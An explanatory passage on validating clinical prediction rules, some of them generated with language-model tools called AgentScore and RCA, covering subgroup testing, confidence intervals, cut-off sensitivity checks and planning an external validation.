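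Testing a rule in subgroups can reveal problems that don't show in the average. Before looking at the results, the hospital should choose subgroups for medical reasons, such as ethnic groups for a BMI rule. If it tests 20 subgroups, one may look bad by chance. The subgroups also have to be large enough. If a rule finds 7 of 10 ill patients in a subgroup, its sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is 35% to 93%. If it finds 70 of 100, the interval is 60% to 79%. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that AgentScore does not enforce fairness between demographic groups and may learn rules that reflect past biases in care or record-keeping.

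Moving the cut-off slightly shows whether a rule depends on an accident of the data. For the glucose rule, interpolating between the percentiles in RCA's summary gives:

| Glucose cut-off | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 77% | 34% | 0.72 |
| 124 | 71% | 25% | 0.73 |
| 130 | 64% | 21% | 0.71 |

The AUROC barely changes, so the rule does not depend on the exact value of 124. The first rule RCA proposed in its walkthrough would fail this check. It required a D-dimer between 0.4 and 0.6 and came from a patient with a D-dimer of 0.58. Lowering the upper limit to 0.55 would exclude the only patient known to support the rule.

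None of these checks replaces external validation. Before seeing the new data, the hospital should write down the rule, its cut-offs, how missing values will be handled and what result would count as failure. For RCA, it should also keep the prompt and language model version unchanged, because a newer model could apply the same rules differently. If the rule fails and someone adjusts a cut-off to fit the new patients, the adjusted rule needs another test on patients whose data were not used to adjust it.

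A useful validation site differs from the original in ways that could affect how well the rule works. For the widened CRT rule, that could mean other types of cancer, other catheters or a different laboratory. The site would also need around 100 patients with CRT to estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points. At a base rate of 10%, that means following about 1,000 patients with catheters, more than three times as many as in the original dataset.
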